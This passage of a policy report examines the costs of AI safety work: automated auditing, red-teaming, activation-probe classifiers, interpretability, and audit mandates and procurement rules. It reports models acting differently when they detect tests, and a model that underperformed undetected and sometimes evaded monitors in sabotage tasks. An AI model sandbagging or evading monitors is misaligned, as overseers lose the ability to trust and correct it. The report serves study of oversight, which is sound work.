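Automation helps most when models can behave in more ways than researchers can test by hand. Anthropic built Petri, a free auditing tool released in October 2025, for this reason. Petri tests for tendencies such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. An auditor model invents a situation and converses with the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcript. A tester therefore pays to run three models, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for a version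 of the tool.

Suppose an audit has 20 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, and the auditor and the target both reread the whole conversation at every exchange. Each reads 210,000 tokens, and the judge reads another 20,000. At $3 per million tokens, the audit costs about $1.30, and 500 audits cost about $660. Having a person spend an hour on each conversation instead would cost $75,000 at METR's rate. A person should still check the transcripts the judge flags. If it flags 5% of them and each takes 20 minutes to check, the review costs $1,250, nearly twice as much as the computing.

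Petri also has upkeep costs. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and countermeasures for models that behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has since donated the tool, so the money spent developing it can benefit many testers. Sharing a tool is a better route to cheap testing than a learning curve within each auditing firm, and so far a developer has voluntarily paid for most of it.

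### Why better defences make testing more expensive

A rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is a good sign for the system, but it also makes testing more expensive. Testers can stop once they find a weakness, but if they find none, they need to have searched long enough for that result to count as evidence that the system is secure.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a weakness in every hour of work, and that it takes them m hours on average. The chance that they will find nothing in t hours is then

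e^(−t/m)

For a 95% chance of finding the weakness, they have to search for about three times m, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The time needed to clear a system therefore rises in proportion to the time needed to break it. If m is 10 minutes, half an hour is enough. If m is 7 hours, about 40 times as long, they need 21 hours, which would cost about $3,150 at METR's rate.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an account of its newer safeguards, reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming over 198,000 attempts. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. By the same formula, this is good evidence that any universal jailbreak would take such testers at least about 570 hours to find, on average. The labour would have cost about $255,000 at $150 an hour. The formula overstates how long the safeguards would hold if real attackers are more skilled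 than the testers or share what they learn, as they may be.

If a mandate required a fixed number of testing hours, a regulator would therefore learn less from them each time defences improved. The required hours would have to increase as safeguards got stronger, and the cost of adequate testing would rise with them. Cheaper testers could offset some of this, but at a learning rate of 20%, offsetting a 40-fold increase would take more than 16 doublings of cumulative production.

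Repeating old attacks costs very little by comparison. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes checking GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, alongside new automated searches. A shared library of old attacks would lower costs with experience, because each discovery makes it cheaper to catch the same weakness in the next model, but it would not help anyone find new weaknesses.

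Human testers also carry knowledge from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that red-teamers who have worked on many of its launches already know its policies and safeguards and have built up techniques. This is the clearest sign of learning by doing in red-teaming, but OpenAI gives no hours or prices, and the testers may have used their experience to search more deeply rather than to charge less. Much of their knowledge is also specific to one customer, so the regular suppliers might keep any savings as profit.

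### A safeguard that became cheaper without a mandate

Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers" are the best example of a rapid fall in the cost of AI safety technology. These classifiers are programs that monitor conversations and block harmful content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that it generates from a written list of what it allows and forbids. Running them takes extra computing every time somebody uses the model, so the usual measure of their cost is overhead, which is the extra computing as a percentage of what the model needs anyway.

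Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that resisted thousands of hours of red-teaming but needed a lot of computing power and refused too many harmless requests. An updated version reduced the computing overhead to 23.7% and refused 0.38% more harmless requests than an unprotected model. Anthropic then replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with a classifier that read them together, which cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased computing by 50%. By January 2026, a further redesign had reduced the overhead to about 1%. It refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of use and was harder to break.

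Most of the saving came from no longer giving every conversation the full check. In the new design, a very cheap check reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap check adds c₁ to the cost of a conversation, the expensive one adds c₂, and a share p of conversations need both, then

overhead = c₁ + p · c₂

Suppose a light check reads every conversation, adding 0.1% overhead, and sends the 2% that look suspicious to a heavier check that would add 50% if it read everything. The total overhead is 0.1% + (2% × 50%), or 1.1%. Many false alarms from the light check are acceptable, because a false alarm leads to another check instead of a refusal.

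The cheap check is a "linear probe", which grew out of interpretability research. As a model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, and w and b are values that researchers set by training the probe on harmful and harmless examples. A high score suggests harmful content. Because the model has already computed x, the probe needs almost no extra computation. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, using a smaller model as a separate filter increased computing costs by about 25%, while the best method of reusing the main model's calculations added only as much work as one more of the model's many layers.

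Overhead fell about 24-fold overall in less than a year. An industry with a learning rate of 20% would need 14 doublings of cumulative production for the same reduction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the new system, reports a 40-fold reduction compared with the version that read questions and answers together. The comparison with the first generation is not exact, because Anthropic measured its own product and estimated the 1% overhead on one model's traffic and the refusal rate on another's. But measurement alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

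Most of this improvement fits induced innovation better than learning by doing in the narrow sense, because Anthropic redesigned the system instead of gradually getting better at running the old one. Developers have commercial reasons to make such changes. One that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would pay $237 million for the first classifiers and about $10 million for the new ones, and customers dislike a model that refuses harmless requests. Red-teaming also contributed by showing which weaknesses the next design had to fix.

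This incentive exists because the safeguard runs on every conversation. A developer that buys an audit twice a year has much less to gain from making audits cheaper. A mandate might therefore lead to more innovation if it required continuous protection or monitoring rather than occasional inspections, provided that someone independent checked that the protection still worked.

The idea may also have spread, as OpenAI introduced its own classifiers that read activations in July 2026. OpenAI may already have been working on them, but two competitors adopted the technique within six months, so its learning curve is not limited to one company. Slower developers have had less reason to follow. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its test was of a known type with existing defences, yet breaking two of the four models cost less than $300. A mandate for these defences would mainly spread a technology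 that is already cheap.

Safeguards can also limit what customers get from a model, which computing overhead doesn't measure. Anthropic reports that when the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a cyber request, an older model answers instead, so customers get roughly the older model's abilities on cyber tasks. And although a given filter gets cheaper over time, the newest models need more protection, and developers keep adding new kinds. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all external use that involves software tools for signs that the model was misbehaving, "with significant compute cost".

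### Breaking a model's activity into features

A probe tests for one property that researchers chose in advance. Interpretability researchers also want to know what else a model represents, which requires a more expensive tool.

Individual activations rarely correspond to individual ideas. A model represents many more ideas than it has activations in each list, so it spreads each idea over many activations and uses each activation for many ideas. Researchers often try to separate the ideas with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few recognisable parts, called features. One feature might respond to mentions of bridges, and another to errors in computer code.

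To build one, researchers choose a layer of the model, run the model on a large body of text, and record the activations for each token. The autoencoder then learns a dictionary of features d₁ to dₙ, and for each list x it finds strengths f₁ to fₙ, none of them negative, such that

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Calling the right-hand side x̂, training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

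‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part measures how much information the features lose, and the second penalizes the use of many features at once. Researchers choose λ to balance the two. The features leave out much of what the model is doing if λ is too high, and each one mixes several ideas if it is too low. The formula doesn't guarantee that the features will make sense to people or that the dictionary will include the features an auditor needs.

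If each token produces 8,000 two-byte numbers in a layer, recording 10 billion tokens would take 160 terabytes for one layer and nearly 13,000 terabytes for 80. Researchers can avoid storing all this data by training the autoencoder while the model runs, but then they have to run the model again for each new attempt.

The features come without names, so someone has to read the passages that activate each one and work out what they have in common. If this took a person five minutes, labelling a million features would take about 83,000 hours and cost $12.5 million at METR's rate. Researchers now use language models for this. One model reads the passages and proposes a description, which researchers can test by asking a model to predict, from the description alone, where else the feature will be active. If this used 2,000 tokens per feature at $1 per million tokens, labelling the million features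 would cost $2,000. The labels can be unreliable, because a description may fit the strongest examples of a feature and miss the weaker ones.

Some laboratories have also removed a cost for other researchers by publishing trained autoencoders for models whose weights anyone can download. A university group can then study the features without paying to find them, which helps the field develop methods and train people. These releases help much less with auditing a leading commercial model, because the auditor needs features from that model and cannot extract them without access to its weights.

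### Tracing one behaviour

A dictionary of features shows what a model represents, but not how it reaches a particular answer. To trace one answer to one prompt, researchers list the features active at each layer and calculate how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. This produces a diagram with a very large number of links, and software removes the weak ones. A person then groups the remaining features, proposes an explanation and tests it on the original model. If suppressing a feature changes the answer as the explanation predicts, the explanation becomes more credible.

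Software handles the calculation, so most of the cost is the expert's time. If each prompt took four hours, tracing 100 prompts would cost $60,000 at METR's rate. That would explain the model's behaviour on only those 100 prompts, but an audit needs conclusions about prompts nobody has tried. AI assistants already do the labelling and may eventually do much of the grouping and testing, but somebody would then have to check their explanations.

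Most of the results apply only to the model studied. Features depend on a model's weights, so for each new model researchers have to train the autoencoder, label the features and trace the behaviour again. The software and the knowledge of how to train an autoencoder well carry over. Much simpler tools also have to be retrained. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the activation patterns differ.

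Retraining does not always restore a tool's accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute tested probes for detecting sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test). The probes worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task with software tools. The results do not show whether the model or the task caused the drop, but either would be a problem for auditors, who mostly care about large models doing complex tasks.

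### Why interpretability has few buyers

Few rules require anyone to buy interpretability tools, and a useful requirement would be hard to write. A company could satisfy an order to "use interpretability methods" by training one autoencoder and submitting the diagrams. It could not satisfy an order to prove that a model is not deceptive, because the methods cannot prove this. If auditors find no active feature for deception, the model may be honest, the autoencoder's dictionary may lack that feature, or the feature's label may be wrong.

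Developers have the model weights and researchers to do the work themselves, and they have growing reasons to do so. Companies now monitor advanced models partly by reading their "chain of thought", the text a model writes while working through a problem. In tests where OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, the model could underperform undetected and could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. This strengthens the case for interpretability research, but it may lead to larger teams inside the companies instead of a market that outside suppliers could learn from.

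The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a policy fellow, argues for public support of interpretability research. It cites companies' estimates that reliably understanding models could take 5 to 10 years, and forecasts that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2027. If both are right, governments will have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind countries that use them. The memo also argues that officials will not trust opaque systems with military or intelligence work, and that the field needs basic research with no immediate commercial return.

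It recommends that the United States make interpretability a strategic priority for research funding. The money could come as grants, prizes, tax credits, advance purchase commitments, or a government promise to be the first customer. Agencies would also sign research agreements in which red teams find weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes uses and interpretability researchers help repair them. When buying AI, agencies would prefer interpretable systems, for example by adding the risk of an opaque system to its price. If an agency put that risk at $2 million, it would choose an interpretable system at $11 million over an opaque one at $10 million.

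The purchasing preference is the part of the plan that resembles mandated demand, and it is also the weakest part. An agency cannot put a price on opacity unless it can rank systems by interpretability. The memo acknowledges that this is difficult and that standard measures may be premature. It suggests that publicly funded research could make ranking possible, so in practice the research would have to come before the purchasing preference.

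Anthropic's probes weaken the claim that companies will not pay for interpretability research, since Anthropic paid for it and saved a great deal of computing. But Anthropic benefited because the probes made its product cheaper to run. A developer would benefit much less from a tool that let outsiders verify its safety claims, and the tool might reveal something the developer would rather not publish. Public money could do the most good by funding tools of this kind.

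### What a government could buy now

Red-teaming and interpretability each include some work that a buyer can specify and some that a buyer can't. The table separates them.

| Product | Can a buyer order the same job again? | What carries over to a new model | What has to be redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming | Yes | Software, old attacks | The search for new attacks |
| Expert red-teaming | Only as a set amount of effort and access | Testers' skill, knowledge of the developer | Most of the search |
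| Probes and activation classifiers | Yes, for a stated type of harm | The method, many training examples | Training, tuning and testing |
| Feature and tracing studies | Rarely | Software, training methods | Features, labels, explanations |

A purchase rule could already require automated red-teaming, though only as a minimum. FAR.AI suggests that governments use its standard as a minimum in public procurement, and cautions that passing does not make a model secure. Buyers can also order expert red-teaming if the contract states how many hours the testers will work, how experienced they are and what access they get. If the testers find nothing, buyers can at least tell from those details how hard a capable team searched.

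A contract for probes can specify a result instead of an amount of effort. For example, it could require the probes to detect 95% of a hidden set of harmful conversations while wrongly flagging at most one harmless conversation in a thousand. The supplier is then free to find the cheapest method that works, as Anthropic did. The buyer has to keep the hidden examples secret and replace them regularly, at a cost that the supplier's price does not include.

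Feature and tracing studies need a comparable test before anyone could sensibly require them. One option is an auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. If interpretability tools found planted faults more often or more cheaply than other methods, a government would have something specific to order, and suppliers would have a fixed target to meet at lower cost. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises in training, so success in the game would justify buying the tool only for use alongside red-teaming in an audit.

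## How much demand audit mandates and procurement rules would create

Governments had begun to require some of this work by late 2026, but most of their rules let developers decide how much outside testing to buy. Among the main laws on frontier models, only the Illinois law requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), all providers of these models must document them, adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than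 10^25 arithmetic operations. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the Act must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They can skip this step if a model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signing is optional, and providers may show by other means that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The number of outside tests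 therefore depends on how many companies sign and how often they release models that differ from earlier ones.

The code is also the rule most likely to create buyers for interpretability tools, because signatories must give outside evaluators adequate access to their models. That access can include a model's activations, its chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. This market is much larger, but its rules will not apply until December 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2028 for the regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Providers will have to show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell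 it and again after a major change. They may do this assessment themselves for most of the sensitive uses. Outside bodies will do it mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside approval.

California and New York have passed laws with nearly identical definitions. Both cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but a developer can truthfully say that none did. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*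 contains the same disclosure rule, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Disclosure rules may create some demand for outside testing, since a developer might not want to report that it had none. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But nobody can predict how many tests developers will buy because of a disclosure rule.

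Illinois went further in 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same thresholds and adds a yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all reasonably necessary materials, but it can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict their notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

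Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complied with the law, including whether it followed its own framework and had adequate internal controls. The law does not require auditors to test the model. They might rerun some evaluations to verify the developer's claims, or they might rely on interviews and records. The law therefore guarantees demand for audits, but not for evaluations, red-teaming or interpretability tools.

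The American federal government's framework is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for developers to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Just Security notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, and argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without a statutory basis. Yet within weeks the administration had cut off public access to Anthropic's newest model over security fears, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

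An October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both describe the result as a de facto licensing system. The latter adds that the administration reportedly finalised the framework in August but declined to publish it. Outside suppliers can hardly invest in meeting a standard they haven't seen. If government staff do the testing, they gain experience, but the framework creates no sales for outside suppliers.

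| Rule | Who it covers | How often | Must an outsider test or audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most advanced models | For each model, with exceptions | Yes, if evaluators are available |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Providers of AI for sensitive uses and regulated products | Before sale and after major changes | Only for some systems |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Yearly review, report for each new model | No |
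| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Yearly review, report for each new model | No |
| Illinois Act, from January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Every year | Yes, for compliance |
| US federal framework | Developers of leading models | Before release | Government access, formally voluntary |

### Four levels of assurance

These rules use words such as "audit" and "assessment" for work of very different depth. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale that would let a buyer specify how much confidence an audit should provide. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information check a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards.

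The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2 they see more non-public material, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and examine the organisation as a whole, including models it uses only internally. At level 4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

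A mandate for level 3 would therefore require audits that no one can yet provide. Brundage and colleagues instead recommend paying for research and pilot audits to make the top two levels feasible and affordable. For levels 1 and 2, they want governments and companies to create more demand. This division fits the evidence from solar panels and scrubbers, where public research helped produce technologies that larger markets later made cheaper.

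Researchers could also use the levels to measure a learning curve by recording the price of a level 2 audit each year. Even if that price fell, adequate oversight could become more expensive. Brundage and colleagues say that higher levels tend to cost more because auditors verify more for themselves, and that the standard of analysis should rise as models become more capable. They expect automation to reduce some costs but not others. If a level 2 audit costs three times as much as a level 1 audit, a developer moving from level 1 to level 2 would need the price of level 2 audits to fall by 67% to keep its bill the same.

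Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations know testing well, but they could also gain customers if governments adopted the proposal.

### When the state is the customer

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements in high-stakes areas such as health and defence. Officials can often add this requirement to contracts without a new law for the whole industry. They can set different audit levels for different contracts, so an AI system used in a hospital might need a level 2 audit while an AI office assistant needs only level 1.

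A mandate applies to every developer within its scope, whereas a purchasing rule applies only to those that want the government's business. In simple terms, a developer will accept the rule if

m · G > A + D

where G is its expected sales to the government, m is the share of those sales that it keeps as profit, A is the cost of the audit, and D is the cost of everything else the audit brings, such as delay and the disclosure of weaknesses. A company that keeps 20% of $200 million in government sales earns $40 million and would readily pay $2 million for an audit. A company that keeps 20% of a $1 million contract earns $200,000 and would walk away. For a large developer the main deterrent is probably D, especially if an audit might uncover something that alarmed its other customers.

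The developers that refuse a purchasing rule may be the ones whose models most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues raise this problem for any scheme that only some companies join. Responsible companies pay for audits that their rivals avoid, and the public remains exposed to the industry's weakest developers. A purchasing rule has more force if many large buyers adopt it, because a developer that refused would then lose much of its market.

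Purchasing rules also create fewer audits than there are contracts. Brundage and colleagues want enterprises and government agencies to rely on shared audits instead of investigating each model themselves. If a thousand agencies buy from eight developers, eight audits a year could serve them all. This avoids much duplicated work, but it gives auditors only eight chances a year to practise.

The number of assessments would be much larger if agencies also required one for every product that other companies build on those models. A benefits office and a hospital might use the same model with different data, instructions and safeguards, so each would need its own assessment. Brundage and colleagues exclude these downstream companies from their proposal, but argue that an audit of one can't be fully credible without an audit of the underlying model.

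### Counting the doublings

The fall in cost along a learning curve depends on how many times cumulative production doubles, which is

number of doublings = log₂(total at the end / total at the start)

The examples here use a learning rate of 12%, close to the rates for the purchase price of scrubbers and nitrogen-oxide catalysts. Suppose a mandate leads to 15 audits a year. The cumulative total rises from 15 at the end of the first year to 75 at the end of the fifth, or 2.3 doublings, and the cost of an audit falls by about 26%. A much wider rule that took the total from 15 to 25,000 assessments would produce 10.7 doublings and reduce the cost by about 75%.

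A law like the one in Illinois would probably require fewer than fifteen audits a year. The Future of Life Institute compares eight leading developers, five American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and three Chinese (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). Some may fall below the Illinois thresholds, and a few companies outside the list may exceed them. A better count should be available soon, because large developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened.

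Replacing 15 audits a year with 8 doesn't change the result of the first calculation, because the total would rise from 8 to 40, which is also 2.3 doublings. When the count starts in the mandate's first year and the yearly number stays constant, the total after n years is always n times the first year's total. The cost therefore falls by 26% in five years and 35% in ten, however many developers the law covers.

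The yearly number matters once we count auditors' existing experience. Nobody has published a count of comparable past jobs, so we assume 50. The table shows what five years under different rules would add.

| Demand | Jobs in five years | Doublings | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audits of the five American developers | 25 | 0.6 | 7% |
| Yearly audits of all eight developers | 40 | 0.8 | 10% |
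| Outside tests of three models a year from each of the eight | 120 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 5,000 mass-market assessments a year | 25,000 | 9.0 | 68% |

Learning would reduce the cost of frontier audits only slightly under any reasonable assumption. With eight audits a year, a learning rate of 5% would cut the cost by 4% in five years, and solar's rate of 20% would cut it by 17%. If auditors had already done 200 comparable jobs instead of 50, a 12% rate would cut it by only 3%. A 10% saving would not make an expensive audit a routine purchase, and general progress in AI could easily lower costs by more in that time.

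### Few hard audits or many easy ones

Only the last row of the table shows demand on a scale resembling solar power's, and the assessments it counts differ from tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A typical mass-market assessment might check whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, whether its records are complete and whether a person can override it. Doing a thousand of these would teach an assessor little about how to find out whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon.

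The 25,000 figure is also an illustration, because the high-risk rules have not started and there is no official count of the systems they will cover. The AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, which should eventually supply that count. Providers may do most of these assessments themselves, so many would not involve an outside assessor, but the assessments could still create a market for testing software. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a stricter rule in Vietnam, where high-risk systems must undergo audits and independent testing before deployment and after significant changes.

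Some experience would carry over from the mass market to frontier audits, because both need software to run tests, store evidence, read transcripts and produce reports. Suppose these shared tasks make up 30% of the cost of a frontier audit and become 68% cheaper, as in the last row of the table. Suppose also that the other 70%, the specialised work, becomes 10% cheaper through yearly audits of eight developers. The whole audit would then cost about 27% less, compared with 10% less from frontier audits alone. Most of the remaining cost would still come from the specialised work.

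To get this benefit, a government has to design both markets with their shared tasks in mind. It could require ordinary assessments to use the same formats for transcripts and test results as frontier audits, so that the same software works for both.

Testing the same few developers much more often could also provide volume. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They propose deep periodic audits of things that change slowly, such as company governance, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of model behavior. One automated check a day on each of eight developers would add up to 2,920 checks a year, all on frontier systems.

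That would be enough repetition to make better software worth building, just as Anthropic benefited from making a safeguard cheaper because it ran on every conversation. The checks would be narrow, however, and repeating a weak check would teach a supplier only how to run that check. The checks might help auditors mainly by showing which changes deserve an expert's attention. In that case, the mandate would lower the cost of oversight by reducing the use of experts, even if their hourly rates stayed the same.

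### A shortage of auditors

Demand produces experience only if there are people to do the work. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee proposed adding a yearly third-party audit to SB 53, starting in 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The final law contains no audit duty. Illinois later allowed about a year and a half between passing its law and the first audits.

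A distant deadline may only postpone the shortage of auditors, because an auditing firm has little reason to hire years before its customers have to pay. A distant deadline works better if suppliers believe the date will hold. The EU has already moved its deadlines for high-risk AI systems once, and any firm that hired assessors in time for the original date now has to wait for the work.

If a mandate takes effect before there are enough auditors, it will probably raise prices at first. Developers facing large fines will keep buying audits as prices rise, so auditors can charge well above their costs. Suppose an audit costs $400,000 to carry out and scarcity pushes the price to $600,000. If five years of experience then cut the cost by 10%, to $360,000, buyers would see no saving until new auditors entered the market and competed. A researcher who tracked prices during the shortage would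 wrongly conclude that experience had made audits more expensive.

High prices attract new suppliers, which is part of how a mandate is supposed to work. The European code weakens this incentive by letting signatories go without an evaluator if they cannot find one after reasonable efforts. The exception protects developers from a duty they cannot fulfil, but it also removes demand when evaluators are scarce, which is when that demand would draw the most people into the field. A regulator could preserve the incentive by requiring the developer to book the next available evaluator and complete the test later.

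The shortage need not involve many people. If an audit takes five specialists three months, eight audits need 120 person-months, or ten people working full-time for a year. But the Illinois duty begins on the same day for every developer that already qualifies. If all eight wanted their audits in the same quarter, they would need 40 specialists at once, and most of those specialists would then have no audit work. Staggering the deadlines through the year would let the same specialists audit several companies, which would also give each of them more practice.

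A rule limited to frontier developers may also attract little private investment in tools unless those tools have other buyers. On the same figures, at 160 hours a month and METR's rate of $150 an hour, the labour for each audit would cost $360,000, and all eight would cost about $2.9 million a year. Software that halved the labour would save the whole industry less than $1.5 million a year, and few investors would build a company around savings that small. Real audits may cost several times as much, but the market would still be small next to what developers spend on their own testing.

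Established firms could fill part of the gap. The Illinois law accepts auditors that contract with safety experts instead of employing them, so an accounting firm could lead an audit and hire a testing group for the technical parts. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar partnerships, along with an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities. Accreditation would help buyers recognise competent auditors, although a demanding programme would make the shortage worse at first. Some of the money would also pay for preparation instead of testing. Cooley advises developers to review governance, record-keeping and the role of legal privilege well before their first audit, which is mostly work for lawyers and compliance staff.

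States can also test AI models themselves. Shanklin (2026) reports in *New York will independently test AI models* that New York's research centre will check AI companies' work instead of taking their word for it. A public laboratory could lower private auditors' costs by training testers and publishing its tools, but it would also compete with them for a small pool of experts and perhaps for some of the work. The learning curve probably depends more on whether the laboratory publishes its methods than on whether the testers work for the state.

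### How common standards pool experience

Eight audits a year provide even less experience if every auditor does them differently. A common standard lets auditors reuse each other's methods. Illinois's law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI auditing is too new to have settled standards of its own. Auditors may borrow from financial auditing, which would help them check internal controls but not decide whether a red team searched hard enough.

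Europe's experience suggests that standards take longer than legislators expect. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in 2023 for standards on high-risk systems. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers providers to the code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a formal standard would.

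The American states are closer to a common standard because they copied much of each other's wording. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds for a large frontier developer and require similar frameworks and reports, so a developer can prepare one set of documents for all three. Illinois also lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's agency has approved, if it includes independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

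If one audit counts in several places, there will be fewer audits. Suppose five governments each require a yearly audit of the same eight developers. If they share a standard but each insist on a separate audit, auditors do 200 audits in five years. If auditors had already done 50, their cumulative experience doubles 2.3 times and the cost of each audit falls by 26%. If the governments accept each other's audits, auditors do only 40 and the cost of each falls by 10%, but each developer pays for one audit a year instead of five. If an audit originally cost $1 million, each developer's yearly bill at the end of the fifth year would be about $900,000 with mutual recognition and $3.7 million without it. Governments should therefore not require duplicate audits merely to create experience.

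A second audit of the same developer can still be worth paying for if it uses different methods, since two teams may find different faults. It would also let auditors learn how much they miss, which they rarely find out from their own work.

Confidentiality limits how much experience auditors can share. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who work with several companies to spread good practices between them. Under the Illinois law, published reports must describe the audit's methods, subject to redactions, so competitors can learn something from each one. But developers can stop auditors from keeping notes or copies, and the state's freedom of information law does not cover any working papers that reach officials. A regulator could ask auditors for a separate record of the tools they used and the kinds of faults they found, leaving out company secrets, so that new auditors could learn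 from other auditors' experience.

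## Subsidies, prizes and advance purchase commitments

Eight audits a year give auditors little practice, and legislators may not want to compel many more. A government or a philanthropist could instead pay developers to buy tests, or promise to buy a tool that nobody has built yet. These schemes are voluntary, so they are easier to pass than a mandate. But the funder must be able to recognise good testing, and some schemes require the funder to describe it years in advance.

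### What the funder pays for

A tax credit refunds part of what a buyer spends on testing, and a voucher pays for a test up to a set limit. Both create demand immediately, but some of the money goes to buyers who would have paid anyway. Suppose developers spend $10 million a year on outside tests, and a 20% credit persuades them to spend $11 million. The government then pays $2.2 million for $1 million of extra testing. Vouchers for hospitals or small companies that have never bought a test would add more sales per dollar, though mostly of simple tests.

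Grants pay evaluators to build tests. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare grants with leaving the work to governments or AI companies. Grants help new suppliers get started and leave room for experiments, but the funder has less control over quality. They suggest asking whether a public body could tell if the finished evaluation didn't work, and how long that would take. A grant can still work when the answers are somewhat uncertain, because the funder can inspect the work in progress and stop paying.

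A prize rewards the first team to solve a stated problem, so the funder doesn't have to pick the winner in advance. Competitors may also together spend far more than the prize. The 26 teams that competed for the $10 million Ansari X Prize, awarded in 2004 for a private spacecraft, spent more than $100 million. But a prize pays for one solution rather than many copies of it, so it can start an industry without taking it far down a learning curve.

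In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to pay for volume. In an August 2026 blog post, the Center for Global Development (CGD) argues that paying for results works well when funders know what they need but not who can best supply it. If nobody succeeds, the funders pay nothing. Yet only a handful of these commitments have followed the first, which began in 2009. CGD attributes this to their size, the time they take to design and the lack of institutions able to run them.

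### What $1.5 billion bought for vaccines

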